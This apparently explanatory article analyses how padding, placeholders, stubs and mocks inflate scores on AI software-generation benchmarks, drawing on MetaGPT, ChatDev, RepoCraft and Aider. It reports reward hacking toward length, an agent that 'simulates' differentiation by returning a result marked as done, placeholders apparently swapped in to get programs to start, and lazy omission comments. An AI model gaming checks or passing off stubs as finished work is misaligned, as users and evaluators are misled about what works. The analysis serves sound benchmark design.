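# How trivial files, placeholder code and padding inflate benchmark scores for AI software generation, and how to prevent it

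## What these benchmarks compare, and how a score can rise without better software

A software-generation system is an AI model, or a group of AI agents working together, that produces a whole program from a written description. Researchers and companies compare these systems on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of requests and a rule for scoring what each system produces. The score can measure how many files and lines the system wrote, whether the program starts, what share of tests it passes, or how many minutes the work took. Each of these measures is a proxy, which means it is easy to measure and people use it in place of what they care about, whether the program does what the user requested. A degenerate output is a program that scores well on a proxy while doing little or none of what the user requested.

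### From a request to a program

Suppose somebody asks for a small expense tracker that lets them enter expenses with a date, an amount and a category, lists the entries, shows the total for each month, and keeps the data when the program is closed. The system usually receives only that text. It returns a repository, which is a folder of files. One file might draw the window and the entry form, another might save the expenses to disk, and a third might add up the months. There may also be a list of the outside libraries the program needs and a short user guide. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical task in the same way, using the puzzle game 2048 as its example. The system gets a requirement in plain language and has to produce a complete program that runs. An expense tracker like this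 needs perhaps 300 lines, which is close to the 300 to 400 lines the paper gives as typical for the model answers in two earlier benchmarks, DevEval and ProjectEval.

Older code-generation tasks were much narrower. Models typically completed a line from its surroundings, or filled in the body of a function whose name and inputs were already fixed (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents*). *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an early software-generation system, used a well-known set of such problems called HumanEval. HumanEval has 164 handwritten tasks, each with a specification, a reference answer and tests. The expense tracker, as a task of that size, would be a single function, `monthly_total(expenses, month)`, which returns the sum for one month. The test writer knows the function's name, so the test can pass it three expenses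 and check that the answer is 42.50.

Fixing a bug is also a narrower task. The program already exists, usually with tests, and one thing about it is wrong. For example, it might list expenses from 31 December under January. A test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards provides most of the evidence needed to judge the repair.

When the request is for a whole expense tracker, the person judging the result cannot know in advance which function a test should call. One system may write a function called `monthly_total`, another may do the sum inside the code that draws the window, and another may build a web page. All of these are legitimate answers, but a test written for one will not run on the others. Several benchmarks avoid this problem, as Zeng and colleagues point out, by giving the system the tests or a skeleton of the code along with the request, but someone who just wants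 an expense tracker has neither to provide.

### Why the first comparisons used simple counts

Researchers met this difficulty as soon as they began comparing whole programs in 2023, with early systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT. For MetaGPT, Hong and colleagues still used tests on function-sized problems, but they judged whole programs by human ratings and by statistics such as file count, line count and running time. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in a later version of *ChatDev* that it is often impractical to develop test cases, by hand or automatically, for software with complex interfaces, frequent user interaction or feedback that varies from run to run.

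Testing whether a generated program works takes more effort than counting its lines or checking that it starts. To check the expense tracker's monthly total, a test has to start the program, find the box for the amount, type 12.50, choose a category, press the save button, wait, and read a number off the screen. Each generated tracker puts these elements in different places under different labels. A tool can record a person's clicks and replay them, but *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a paper on generating web applications, describes such recordings as often fragile and laborious to maintain as the program changes. It also says that a web application comes with no ready-made tests, and that terminal and compiler output does not directly show whether the application works. Counting lines takes one command and works on any program in any language, and checking that a program starts takes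 a few seconds.

So the early choice was reasonable, given the budget. It was also weak. Zeng and colleagues call many of these measures superficial, and their examples include a search for words like "TODO" as a measure of completeness and a check that the program runs without crashing. Neither involves adding up a single month of expenses. Here is a function that a system might write for the tracker:

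```python
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    # add logic here
    return 0
```

The comment is a placeholder, meaning text or code that marks where an implementation should be. The whole function is a stub, meaning the rest of the program can call it but it does no real work. Deleting the comment removes the placeholder but leaves the stub, so the tracker still reports a total of zero for every month. Padding, a different defect, is code that adds files or lines without adding behaviour, such as a currency-conversion module that no other part of the tracker uses, or the same date check copied into five files. Even a tracker that works perfectly can contain a lot of padding.

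Managers were counting lines of code long before anyone counted them for AI systems, and some programmers disliked the practice. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra criticized measuring "programmer productivity" in lines produced per month. He called this a very costly unit because it "encourages the writing of insipid code". If people insisted on counting lines, he wrote, they should treat them as "lines spent", and the conventional wisdom put the count "on the wrong side of the ledger". Somebody must later read, correct and maintain every line, so on this view a tracker that does its job in 300 lines is better than one that does the same job in 900. The argument has not settled the matter in practice. A 2025 blog post, *It's striking so quickly the industry forgets that lines of code isn't a measure of productivity*, quotes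 Dijkstra's remarks again because its author thinks the industry has forgotten them.

### Goodhart's law

Dijkstra's complaint about insipid code is an example of a more general problem, which is that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, traces the law to monetary policy in the early 1970s. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed a more immediate target to guide them. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had, until then, kept the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year,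 Goodhart remarked that any pattern observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line and says he based it on only limited observation.

Most people today quote the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her paper, *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), dealt with the audit of British universities, and McIntyre (2000), in a short note on the law's history, credits the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin with leading the way a year earlier. Goodhart's sentence is harder to remember but more exact about what fails. For example, among expense trackers that people wrote for their own use, the longer ones probably do more. This regularity holds because nobody was trying to write a long one.

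*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which such a regularity can fail. It considers someone who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and who keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. For the tracker, G is how well the program serves its user, and M is the program's line count.

The mildest variant is *regressional*, which in its simplest form means that M equals G plus random noise. A tracker's length depends partly on how much it does and partly on how wordy its code is, so a person who keeps the longest of twenty trackers selects for both. If usefulness and wordiness are independent, follow normal distributions and vary by the same amount, then on average half of the longest tracker's extra length over the average comes from wordiness, though it still has the highest expected usefulness of the twenty. Manheim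 and Garrabrant stress that only a perfect measure avoids this problem.

That reassurance does not apply to the *extremal* variant, where the search reaches a range in which the old relationship no longer holds. Between 200 and 600 lines, extra lines may well mean that the tracker has gained a search box or a monthly chart. At 20,000 lines, the code is far longer than the request could need, so the surplus must be something other than useful features.

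How much harm comes from selecting for high scores depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model, in which the proxy is the goal plus a discrepancy. When the discrepancies are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. When extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so choosing a higher score there tends to mean choosing a worse result. The paper is mathematical and includes no measurements of software. Line counts may still be an example of the second case, since padding is easy to produce and has no natural limit, whereas the share of tests passed cannot exceed 100 per cent.

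In the *causal* variant, somebody changes the measured feature directly instead of selecting among programs. For example, a developer notices that trackers split over several files tend to work better, probably because careful design leads to both separate files and a working program. The developer then instructs the system to use at least twelve files. The system cuts the same program into twelve pieces, which triples the file count but leaves the tracker's behavior unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example for written answers. A reward model (a model that scores outputs so that other models can learn from the scores) may learn to favor length because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

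The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that wants first place on a public leaderboard, and knows the ranking rewards lines of code, might have its system add a dozen report modules that nothing in the tracker uses. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. A ranking by line count similarly gives companies a reason to add unused modules, which are very easy to produce.

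The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically sound, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that failed under policy pressure, and he stressed that people change their behaviour to meet a target. The distinctions are still useful to benchmark designers, because a remedy for one variant may do nothing for another. For example, a limit of 1,000 lines rules out the 20,000-line tracker but does not stop a company from padding its tracker to 990 lines.

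### Four routes to an inflated score

The variants explain why a proxy diverges from a goal, but not who did what. Suppose four systems each return a 900-line expense tracker where 300 lines would have been enough, and a benchmark gives all four the same high mark for size. The extra 600 lines could have a different cause in each system.

One system contains a model that its developers trained on the metric. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if longer programs scored better during training, the model will tend to write longer programs, even if nobody wanted padding or noticed it. Raising a score through a flaw in how it is computed, instead of by doing the task, is usually called reward hacking, whether or not anything like a plan was involved.

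The developer of another system left the model unchanged and tuned the instructions, the number of agents, and the rule for when a reviewing agent sends work back for "more complete" code. A developer can tune a system to the benchmark deliberately, or do so gradually by keeping, in good faith, many small changes that each raised the score.

Selection can raise a score without any change to the system. Somebody ran it ten times and reported the longest tracker. The effect can be large even for a yes-or-no measure. If a system produces a tracker that starts in half of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five will start is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Reporting the best of five is honest if the report says so, but listing that result in a table next to other systems' single attempts is misleading.

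The last system is verbose, though no one optimised it for the benchmark. It explains each step in comments, gives every spending category its own class, and checks each amount in three places. Some of the extra code may be useful, such as a check that rejects a negative amount typed by mistake. A verbose tracker can be a good program and still score higher than it should because of its size.

Verbosity involves no intent to raise the score, while the other routes may or may not, and the count is 900 lines in every case. A benchmark's author can refuse to reward the surplus on the basis of that count, but would need evidence from outside the score to accuse anyone of cheating. Running the system again and counting every run removes any gain from selection. If the developer publishes the system's instructions and settings, they may include a demand for twelve files, and running the system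 without that demand shows how much it contributed. It is harder to tell whether a model was trained towards length or is merely wordy, because in both cases the habit is in the model itself and may persist when the instructions change. An outsider would need the training records, or a copy of the model from before that training for comparison.

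## Counting files and lines

A program's file and line counts rise with every file or line added, even if the addition is useless. Early comparisons of software-generation systems nevertheless treated larger programs as better, and at least one recent benchmark still marks them as better in its results.

### MetaGPT's size and productivity figures

MetaGPT imitates a software company, with agents in the roles of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. Hong and colleagues compared it with ChatDev, which also gives its agents company roles, on SoftwareDev, their own set of 70 requests. The main comparison uses seven of them, including a snake game, a tank battle game and a program for managing customer records. MetaGPT's programs averaged 5.1 files and 251.4 lines, compared with 1.9 files and 77.5 lines for ChatDev's. Hong and colleagues count this difference in MetaGPT's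 favour.

They also report "productivity", the number of tokens a system used divided by the number of lines it produced. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Lower is better, presumably because an efficient system uses fewer tokens per line. MetaGPT used 124.3 tokens per line and ChatDev used 248.9.

This ratio improves whenever a system adds lines that take fewer tokens than its average line. If a system has used T tokens on N lines and then adds L lines at t tokens each, its ratio changes from T / N to (T + tL) / (N + L), which is lower exactly when t is lower than T / N. ChatDev averages 248.9 tokens per line, so any extra line that took fewer would improve its score, and a line such as `OPTION_17 = 17` takes about ten.

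If ChatDev were modified to add an average of 3.3 unused files and 180 unused lines per program, it would add about 23 files and 1,260 lines over the seven tasks.

| | Files | Lines | Lines per file | Tokens | Tokens per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 1.9 | 77.5 | 40.8 | 19,292 | 248.9 |
| MetaGPT | 5.1 | 251.4 | 49.3 | 31,255 | 124.3 |
| ChatDev with padding | 5.2 | 257.5 | 49.5 | 21,092 | 81.9 |

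The padded ChatDev beats MetaGPT on every size and productivity figure, and the snake game plays as it did before. Nothing suggests that either team padded its programs, but no one could tell from these figures. MetaGPT also did better on two measures that padding would not have changed. Human graders gave its programs higher marks for running properly, and people had to correct them less often (0.83 corrections per program, against 2.5 for ChatDev).

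Other experiments in the same paper give reasons to distrust the size figures. In one, Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT and ran the remaining system on two tasks. It wrote 205 lines on average with every role except the architect. Adding the architect reduced the average to 191, and the shorter programs needed fewer corrections and ran better. Ranking the two versions by line count would have favored the one without the architect, though two tasks are very little evidence.

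The productivity figure, tokens per line, has a similar problem. In one version of MetaGPT, the engineer agent runs its own code and repairs the errors, which reduced human corrections from 2.25 to 0.83 per program. Tokens per line fell only slightly, from 126.5 to 124.3, and only because the programs also grew, from 194.6 lines to 251.4. If the programs had stayed the same length, the tokens spent on debugging would have raised the figure to 160.6, a worse productivity score for programs that needed fewer corrections.

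A longer program can also be contrary to what the user asked for. In two of the seven requests, for a spreadsheet viewer and for the customer-records program, the user wants something concise and "not over-designed". In Hong and colleagues' breakdown by task for MetaGPT without the repair step, the customer-records program has 73 lines, while the spreadsheet viewer has 219, more than the snake game's 196. If more lines count as better in the average, the 73-line program is the weakest of these results, although its user asked for brevity. Hong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that MetaGPT produces the most code of the comparable systems and still has difficulty with complex, real-world requirements.

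### The same systems in ChatDev's comparison

Qian and colleagues ran the same two systems and found almost no difference in program size. ChatDev's programs averaged 4.39 files and 144.3 lines, and MetaGPT's averaged 4.42 files and 153.3 lines. MetaGPT wrote 6 per cent more lines than ChatDev in this paper, compared with more than three times as many in the other.

The two comparisons used different models and different tasks. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4 on their seven requests, whereas Qian and colleagues used the older ChatGPT-3.5 on requests from their own collection of 1,200, which covers games, education, work and daily life. Each table may be accurate for its own setting, despite the disagreement. Since a line count depends on the system, the model and the set of requests, it makes little sense to compare counts from different papers.

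Qian and colleagues also included GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. Its programs averaged 3.95 files and 70.2 lines. They remark that the larger codebases of the multi-agent systems "may enhance the software's functionality and integrity". Their reason is that agents in the recorded dialogues often proposed features nobody had requested, such as a graphical window or a harder level in a game. Some users would welcome these features, but the size table doesn't show whether the extra lines implemented them or were padding.

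On these data, Hong and colleagues' productivity formula gives about 102 tokens per line for GPT-Engineer, 159 for ChatDev and 191 for MetaGPT. MetaGPT falls from first place to last, and GPT-Engineer ranks first, although it is the simplest system and has the lowest overall quality score in Qian and colleagues' evaluation.

### How RepoCraft measures size and behaviour

By 2025 researchers were setting much larger tasks. *RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepoCraft, a benchmark that asks a system to build counterparts of six well-known Python projects from general descriptions. The smallest original is requests, a library for sending web requests, with 17 files and 2,793 lines. The largest is SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, with 699 files and 218,924 lines. The benchmark renames each project to make it harder for a model to recall the original. For example, requests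 becomes HttpEasy and the machine-learning library scikit-learn becomes MLKit-Py. The paper also presents ZeroRepo, a system that draws a graph of the planned features, files and functions before it writes any code.

The results table has upward arrows, which usually mean that higher is better, beside the numbers of files, lines and tokens as well as the share of tests passed. Luo and colleagues explain that they want to reward "realistically sized repositories". Upward arrows suit this aim poorly because they set no upper limit. One version of HttpEasy that ZeroRepo wrote has 15,559 lines, more than five times as many as the human-written library, so it ranks above the original on this measure. Distance from the original's size, in either direction, would have matched the stated aim better.

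RepoCraft counts lines with some care. It removes blank lines, comments and docstrings (the descriptive text at the head of a Python function), so filling a program with comments does not raise its count. It also leaves out folders of tests and examples. The choice of what to count can greatly change the result. In Hong and colleagues' results for all 70 requests, the version of MetaGPT without the repair step averaged 192 lines of code and 240 lines of planning documents, so counting everything in the folder would have more than doubled its size.

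It does not stop padding made of real code, and layout still affects the count. These two calls do the same thing:

```python
save(date, amount, category)

save(
    date,
    amount,
    category,
)
```

The first takes one line and the second takes five, with no blank lines or comments in either. Running the same automatic formatter over every program before counting removes much of this difference. Counting tokens, as RepoCraft also does, is less sensitive to line breaks. Neither method helps with a date check copied into five files, because each copy is real code with ordinary formatting.

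**Coverage.** RepoCraft also measures how much of the original's range a program covers. Luo and colleagues drew up a list of categories for each project from its official documentation. HttpEasy has 22 of them, such as proxy support and cookie handling. The evaluation then matches each feature of the generated program to the nearest category, or to none, and a language model corrects the matches. If K is the number of categories,

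coverage = (categories with at least one matching feature) / K.

One match per category is enough, and further features cannot reduce the score. The expense tracker has categories for entering, listing, totalling and saving expenses, so four functions with suitable names would score 100 per cent, even if one of them were the stub `monthly_total`, which always returns zero.

For systems that write a structured plan first, Luo and colleagues take the features from the plan rather than from the code. A log in their appendix follows an agent writing a class for the SymPy counterpart that should, among other things, differentiate special functions. The agent's notes describe code that checks whether the function's name is on an allowed list and then "simulates" the differentiation by returning an expression marked as if the work had been done. Such a class corresponds to a feature in the plan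 and adds lines that remain after comments are removed, even though it does not do the differentiation.

A related measure, novelty, is the share of features that fit no category, and higher scores are again treated as better. Luo and colleagues note that new features may not be useful and advise reading novelty together with correctness. On novelty alone, a web-request library could score higher by adding an unrelated feature such as weather forecasts.

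**Tests.** Luo and colleagues plainly see the weakness of these measures, because they write that "simple measures of repository size or coverage are insufficient" for judging whether a system has implemented the right algorithms correctly. They therefore built 1,052 tasks from the original projects' own tests, after removing trivial ones such as checks of text formatting. The evaluation handles each task in three steps:

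1. An AI agent searches the generated program for a function or class that might do what the task describes.
2. A language model judges five times whether the candidate really matches, and the majority decides. After a rejection the search starts again, and after three failed attempts the program counts as lacking the feature.
3. The agent rewrites the original test to fit the names in the generated program, and runs it.

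This procedure is useful because a test writer cannot know in advance what a generated program will call its functions. The vote in the second step gives the share of tasks for which the feature seems to be present, and the test in the third gives the share for which it works. The test is necessary because the vote accepts too many candidates. When people checked 200 tasks for each of two systems, they agreed with only about 78 per cent of the candidates that the vote had accepted.

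Luo and colleagues also ran the procedure on the original human-written projects, which passed 81.0 per cent of the tests. Since the original code presumably satisfies its own tests, most of the missing 19 points must come from errors in the procedure, such as finding the wrong function or rewriting a test badly. A generated program that passes 70 per cent is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

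### Larger programs that pass fewer tests

When a table lists both sizes and test results, readers can check whether the two are correlated. Luo and colleagues ran five methods with both o3-mini and Qwen3-Coder, and Qwen3-Coder wrote more lines on average with every method.

| Method | Lines, o3-mini | Tests passed | Lines, Qwen3-Coder | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 225 | 4.5% | 327 | 3.2% |
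| ChatDev | 410 | 2.6% | 541 | 6.9% |
| OpenHands | 292 | 5.1% | 458 | 5.8% |
| Paper2Code | 548 | 6.0% | 1,365 | 4.9% |
| ZeroRepo | 23,977 | 69.7% | 36,941 | 57.3% |

The larger output passed fewer tests with MetaGPT, Paper2Code and ZeroRepo, but more with ChatDev and OpenHands. Several of the differences are about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. ZeroRepo's difference is harder to attribute to chance. With Qwen3-Coder, it wrote 54 per cent more lines, but its pass rate was 12.4 percentage points lower.

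Length did not necessarily cause the failures. On the counterpart of the data-analysis library pandas, ZeroRepo wrote fewer lines with Qwen3-Coder than with o3-mini (32,387 against 37,331) and still passed far fewer tests (48.0 per cent against 81.4). Qwen3-Coder seems to produce the lower pass rate whether it writes more lines or fewer. Even so, ranking by lines is misleading, because on average it favours the version of ZeroRepo that passes fewer tests.

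Size and correctness rise together across very different systems. The methods that wrote a few hundred lines passed almost no tests, Claude Code passed 33.9 per cent with about 10,600 lines, and ZeroRepo passed the most with more than twice as many lines. Nobody can rebuild pandas in 300 lines, so at this scale a small program is nearly always incomplete. The relationship is much less reliable among fairly large programs. On the counterpart of the web framework Django, Claude Code wrote 34,302 lines and passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, while ZeroRepo with o3-mini wrote 27,647 and passed 74.1 per cent.

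On HttpEasy, the longer programs passed fewer tests. The human-written original has 2,793 lines and passes 72.3 per cent. ZeroRepo's program had 6,192 lines with o3-mini and passed 64.0 per cent, while its program with Qwen3-Coder had 15,559 lines and passed 54.0 per cent. Yet these two programs covered 100 and 95.5 per cent of the categories. Coverage was even less informative on MLKit-Py, where Gemini CLI and Claude Code both covered 59.6 per cent, but Claude Code passed 27.5 per cent of the tests and Gemini CLI passed none. A score of zero suggests a single fault that breaks everything, such as a package that will not load, but the user would still have nothing that works.

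The paper's abstract combines results from two runs of ZeroRepo. The nearly 36,000 lines of code, 3.9 times the output of Claude Code, come from the run with Qwen3-Coder, while the 81.5 per cent coverage and 69.7 per cent of tests passed come from the run with o3-mini. No single run achieved all three. The o3-mini run produced about 24,000 lines, 2.3 times as many as Claude Code, which is still a strong result.

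The paper also uses growth in lines as evidence that plans turn into code. On MLKit-Py, ZeroRepo added about 983 lines in each of 30 planning rounds, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI levelled off at 3,000 to 4,000 lines. The growth curves come without test results, so they don't show how much of the added code worked. Later lines also added less to coverage, even though coverage is a lenient standard. Between the tenth and the twenty-fifth round, the program grew by about 14,700 lines and coverage rose from 80.9 to 87.2 per cent, or three more of the 47 categories.

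Some of the size of these results comes from the benchmark's own instructions. After each round, a standard prompt asked agents such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI whether any feature was missing or could be better, and told them not to stop "just because you are concerned about complexity". The prompt is reasonable, since an agent that gives up after one round would tell us little about its abilities, but the resulting line counts partly measure how far agents followed the instruction to keep going.

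### Splitting a program into more parts

Splitting the same program into more files, as in the twelve-file tracker, can make the program worse. *Repo0* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when the number of files is left to the model.

The Repo0 system plans a program as a set of components, which it later turns into files. Before writing the code, it splits and merges the components according to fixed rules. One rule uses cohesion, which measures how closely a component's duties belong together. Cohesion is the share of possible pairs of duties that the plan links, and n duties make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose one component of the expense tracker handles entering, saving, listing and totalling expenses. These four duties make six pairs. If the plan links three of the pairs, cohesion is 0.5. This is below the threshold of two thirds, so Repo0 may split the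 component if it has enough duties. Under another rule, Repo0 may merge two components if they share more than 70 per cent of their combined duties and the plan also links them. The process ends when no rule leads to another split or merger.

Chen and colleagues compared this procedure with letting the language model restructure the plan freely for one, three or five rounds. They tested both on the RepoCraft counterpart of statsmodels, a statistics library. With the rules, the program passed 85.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 81.9 per cent without restructuring. When the model restructured the plan freely, it tended to break the program into too many pieces, and both coverage and the share of tests passed fell after the first round, though novelty sometimes rose slightly.

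This result covers one library and one model, and the paper gives no file or line counts, so the number of tests lost per additional file is unknown. Another table in the paper gives the pass rate without restructuring as 73.5 per cent instead of 81.9, for what appears to be the same setting. The direction of the effect is the same with either figure, and it is plausible because every split creates a boundary across which two pieces of code must agree on names and data, which adds another place for a mistake. A benchmark that rewards file counts encourages these splits.

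### More code in working software teams

Two large studies from 2026 suggest that line counts are a poor measure of software in companies too, even though people there have little reason to keep code that does nothing.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the study could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Both coding assistants and more independent agents made developers more productive at writing code, but the gains did not carry over fully to the software that firms produced. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes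 needed revision. Slashdot reported the finding under the headline *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, together increased the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180 per cent, but the number of projects by only 50 per cent. IT Brew reports that, in the study, lines of code rose by 741 per cent with agents that work alongside a developer. Counting lines would suggest that these agents made developers more than eight times as productive, but pull requests (changes submitted for review) rose by 65 per cent and software releases by 20 per cent.

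Neither study shows that the additional code was padding. Releases vary in size, and some may have contained more features than before. Good code can also sit in a queue because nobody has had time to read it. The studies do establish that even a very large increase in lines is weak evidence of an increase in finished software. The results on review also support Dijkstra's view of lines as something spent, since other people had to take the time to read them.

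### What a count can legitimately show

A very low count can expose a failure before anyone runs the code. When Luo and colleagues ran MetaGPT with o3-mini on MLKit-Py, it returned 95 lines, compared with 65,972 in scikit-learn. That difference shows that most of a machine-learning library is missing, and the code passed only 6.3 per cent of the tests.

A minimum line count can reject programs that partly work. Gemini CLI's version of HttpEasy has 420 lines in a single file, about 15 per cent of the original's length, and passes 40.0 per cent of the tests. A minimum of half the original's length would have rejected it along with the empty programs. It is safer to set the minimum very low and have a person review any program below it instead of rejecting it automatically. A program should get no credit for exceeding the minimum, because a system can pad its code to reach any published figure.

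Size also gives a rough idea of how much work a program will take to read and maintain, but it should be used to compare programs only when they do the same things and perform equally well on the tests. Lines per percentage point of tests passed is a poor general score because it favours a system that does only the easiest fifth of the job. On HttpEasy, the human-written library needs 39 lines per point, ZeroRepo with o3-mini 97, and ZeroRepo with Qwen3-Coder 288, which seems a sensible order. But OpenHands with o3-mini has by far the best ratio of these, at fewer than four lines per point, although it wrote only 72 lines and passed just 20.5 per cent of the tests.

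Once tests have shown that a program works, its size shows how large a program the system can generate. ZeroRepo's MLKit-Py, written with o3-mini, has 31,596 lines in 266 files and passes 73.5 per cent of the tests, compared with 85.1 per cent for scikit-learn. This means that the system kept hundreds of files consistent enough for most of the tested functions to work, which a 300-line tracker could not demonstrate.

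A claim about code size should include the size of each project as well as the average, because one large program can dominate the mean. Claude Code averaged about 10,600 lines per project on RepoCraft, but that average doesn't represent any of its larger programs well. Its counterpart to Django contains more than half of the lines it wrote for the six projects, and its version of HttpEasy has 436 lines.

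## Checking for placeholders and stubs

A stub adds as much to a line count as a working function of the same length. Researchers have therefore also looked for unfinished code directly. The simplest way is to search a program for text indicating that something is missing.

### ChatDev's completeness score

Qian and colleagues define completeness as the percentage of programs without any "placeholder" code snippets. ChatDev scored 0.56 in their comparison, so 44% of its programs contained at least one placeholder. GPT-Engineer scored 0.50 and MetaGPT 0.48. Qian and colleagues multiply completeness by two other measures to get a combined quality score.

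If any placeholder makes a program count as incomplete, one counts the same as forty, and longer programs have more chances to fail. If every function had an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a placeholder, 82 per cent of programs with ten functions would be free of them, but only 36 per cent of programs with fifty. A system could therefore raise its score by writing fewer functions. Reporting the share of unfinished functions would remove this effect, but a system could then lower that share by padding the program with finished functions it never uses.

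ChatDev's agents write the code, fill in what is unfinished, review it, then run it and repair the errors. Qian and colleagues also measured the programs after each of these stages. Executability here is the share of programs that compile and start.

| Stopped after | Completeness | Executability |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.410 | 0.77 |
| Code completion | 0.625 | 0.74 |
| Review | 0.575 | 0.81 |
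| Testing | 0.560 | 0.88 |

The completion stage removed many placeholders, as its designers intended. Completeness then fell in both later stages while executability rose. The last drop is small and may be chance, but another plausible explanation is that replacing a crashing function with a placeholder is a quick way to get a program to start. Anyone who looked only at executability would miss the fall in completeness.

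"Method Not Implemented" was the most common topic between the reviewing and programming agents during the review stage, making up 34.85 per cent of their discussions. Qian and colleagues attribute this to unclear requirements and to placeholder tags in the Python code. Despite these discussions, more programs contained placeholders after the review than before it.

### Stubs without a placeholder

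The search also misses a lot. None of the following code for the expense tracker contains the word "placeholder" or "TODO":

```python
# Empty body
def save_expenses(expenses, path):
    pass

# Constant return value
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    return 0

# Hard-coded data
def load_expenses(path):
    return [("2026-03-02", 12.50, "food"),
            ("2026-03-09", 30.00, "travel")]

# Mocked service
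class Database:
    def __init__(self):
        self.rows = []

    def save(self, expense):
        self.rows.append(expense)

# Renamed marker
def delete_expense(expense_id):
    # simplified for this version
    return True
```

With `load_expenses`, the tracker shows the same two expenses every time it starts, whatever the user saved. The tracker would still look convincing in a screenshot. Qian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that agents asked for an information management system may similarly use static key-value data instead of an external database.

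The `Database` class is a mock, a stand-in that imitates another component. It has the name and `save` method of a real storage service, but it loses every expense when the user closes the program. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), an analysis of 1,154 forum posts by developers, includes a case in which an agent "hallucinated external services, then mocked out the hallucinated external services". The parts worked together but connected to nothing real. This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

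The comment in `delete_expense` does indicate that something is missing, but in words that are not on the list. The evaluator can add "simplified" to the list, but the next model may write "basic version". A developer could get a perfect completeness score by telling the system never to write the listed words, without replacing any stubs.

### Aider's refactoring benchmark

A check on the code's structure doesn't depend on how comments are worded. Aider, a coding assistant that uses a language model to edit files, introduced such a check in December 2023 because GPT-4 Turbo kept replacing code with comments such as "…include original method body…". Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark designed to provoke and measure these omissions.

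The benchmark uses abstract syntax trees. Python builds such a tree when it reads a program, with one node for each grammatical element, such as a function definition, a loop, a comparison or a number. Comments and blank lines produce no nodes. For this working version of `monthly_total`, Python's `ast` module produces 33 nodes:

```python
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    total = 0
    for e in expenses:
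        if e.month == month:
            total += e.amount
    return total
```

The stub that returns zero has only six syntax tree nodes: the function, its argument list, the two arguments, the return statement and the zero. Adding a long comment above `return 0` would not change the count.

Aider's script searched nine popular Python projects for methods with at least 100 to 250 nodes, in classes at least twice as large as the method. It found 89 suitable files, and each became a task. The model has to move one method out of its class, make it a separate function with the same name, and update the calls to it. The script picked only methods that make no use of the object they belong to, so the move is little more than cutting and pasting. A result passes if it meets four conditions:

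1. The file is still valid Python.
2. The method now exists as a separate function at the top level of the file.
3. The new function has about as many nodes as the original method.
4. The original class is still there and has shrunk by about the same number of nodes.

The node count in the third condition exposes missing code. If a comment and one line of code replace a 150-node method, nearly all of the method's nodes are gone.

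GPT-4 Turbo passed 20 per cent of the tasks with Aider's existing format for edits. It passed 61 per cent when it wrote its edits as unified diffs, a common format that marks each removed and added line. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. An older version of GPT-4 improved from 26 to 59 per cent, although 28 per cent of the files were too long for it to read. Telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000 lowered the scores.

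The title's "3X less lazy" refers to the comments. The pass rate rose from 20 to 61 per cent, or about 36 more tasks, but only eight fewer tasks had lazy comments. Unless GPT-4 Turbo often dropped code without leaving a comment, most of the improvement must have had another cause, probably fewer edits that broke the file or failed to apply. The pass rate therefore measures overall editing skill, not just laziness.

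Aider calls the test a basic sanity check and "not a rigorous test that the refactor was performed correctly". Changing a plus to a minus leaves the node count unchanged. The check works at all only because the original code is known, and a correct cut-and-paste must have about the same size. Nobody knows how many nodes a new expense tracker should have. This version of `monthly_total` has 26 nodes and returns the same totals as the 33-node one:

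```python
def monthly_total(expenses, month):
    return sum(e.amount for e in expenses if e.month == month)
```

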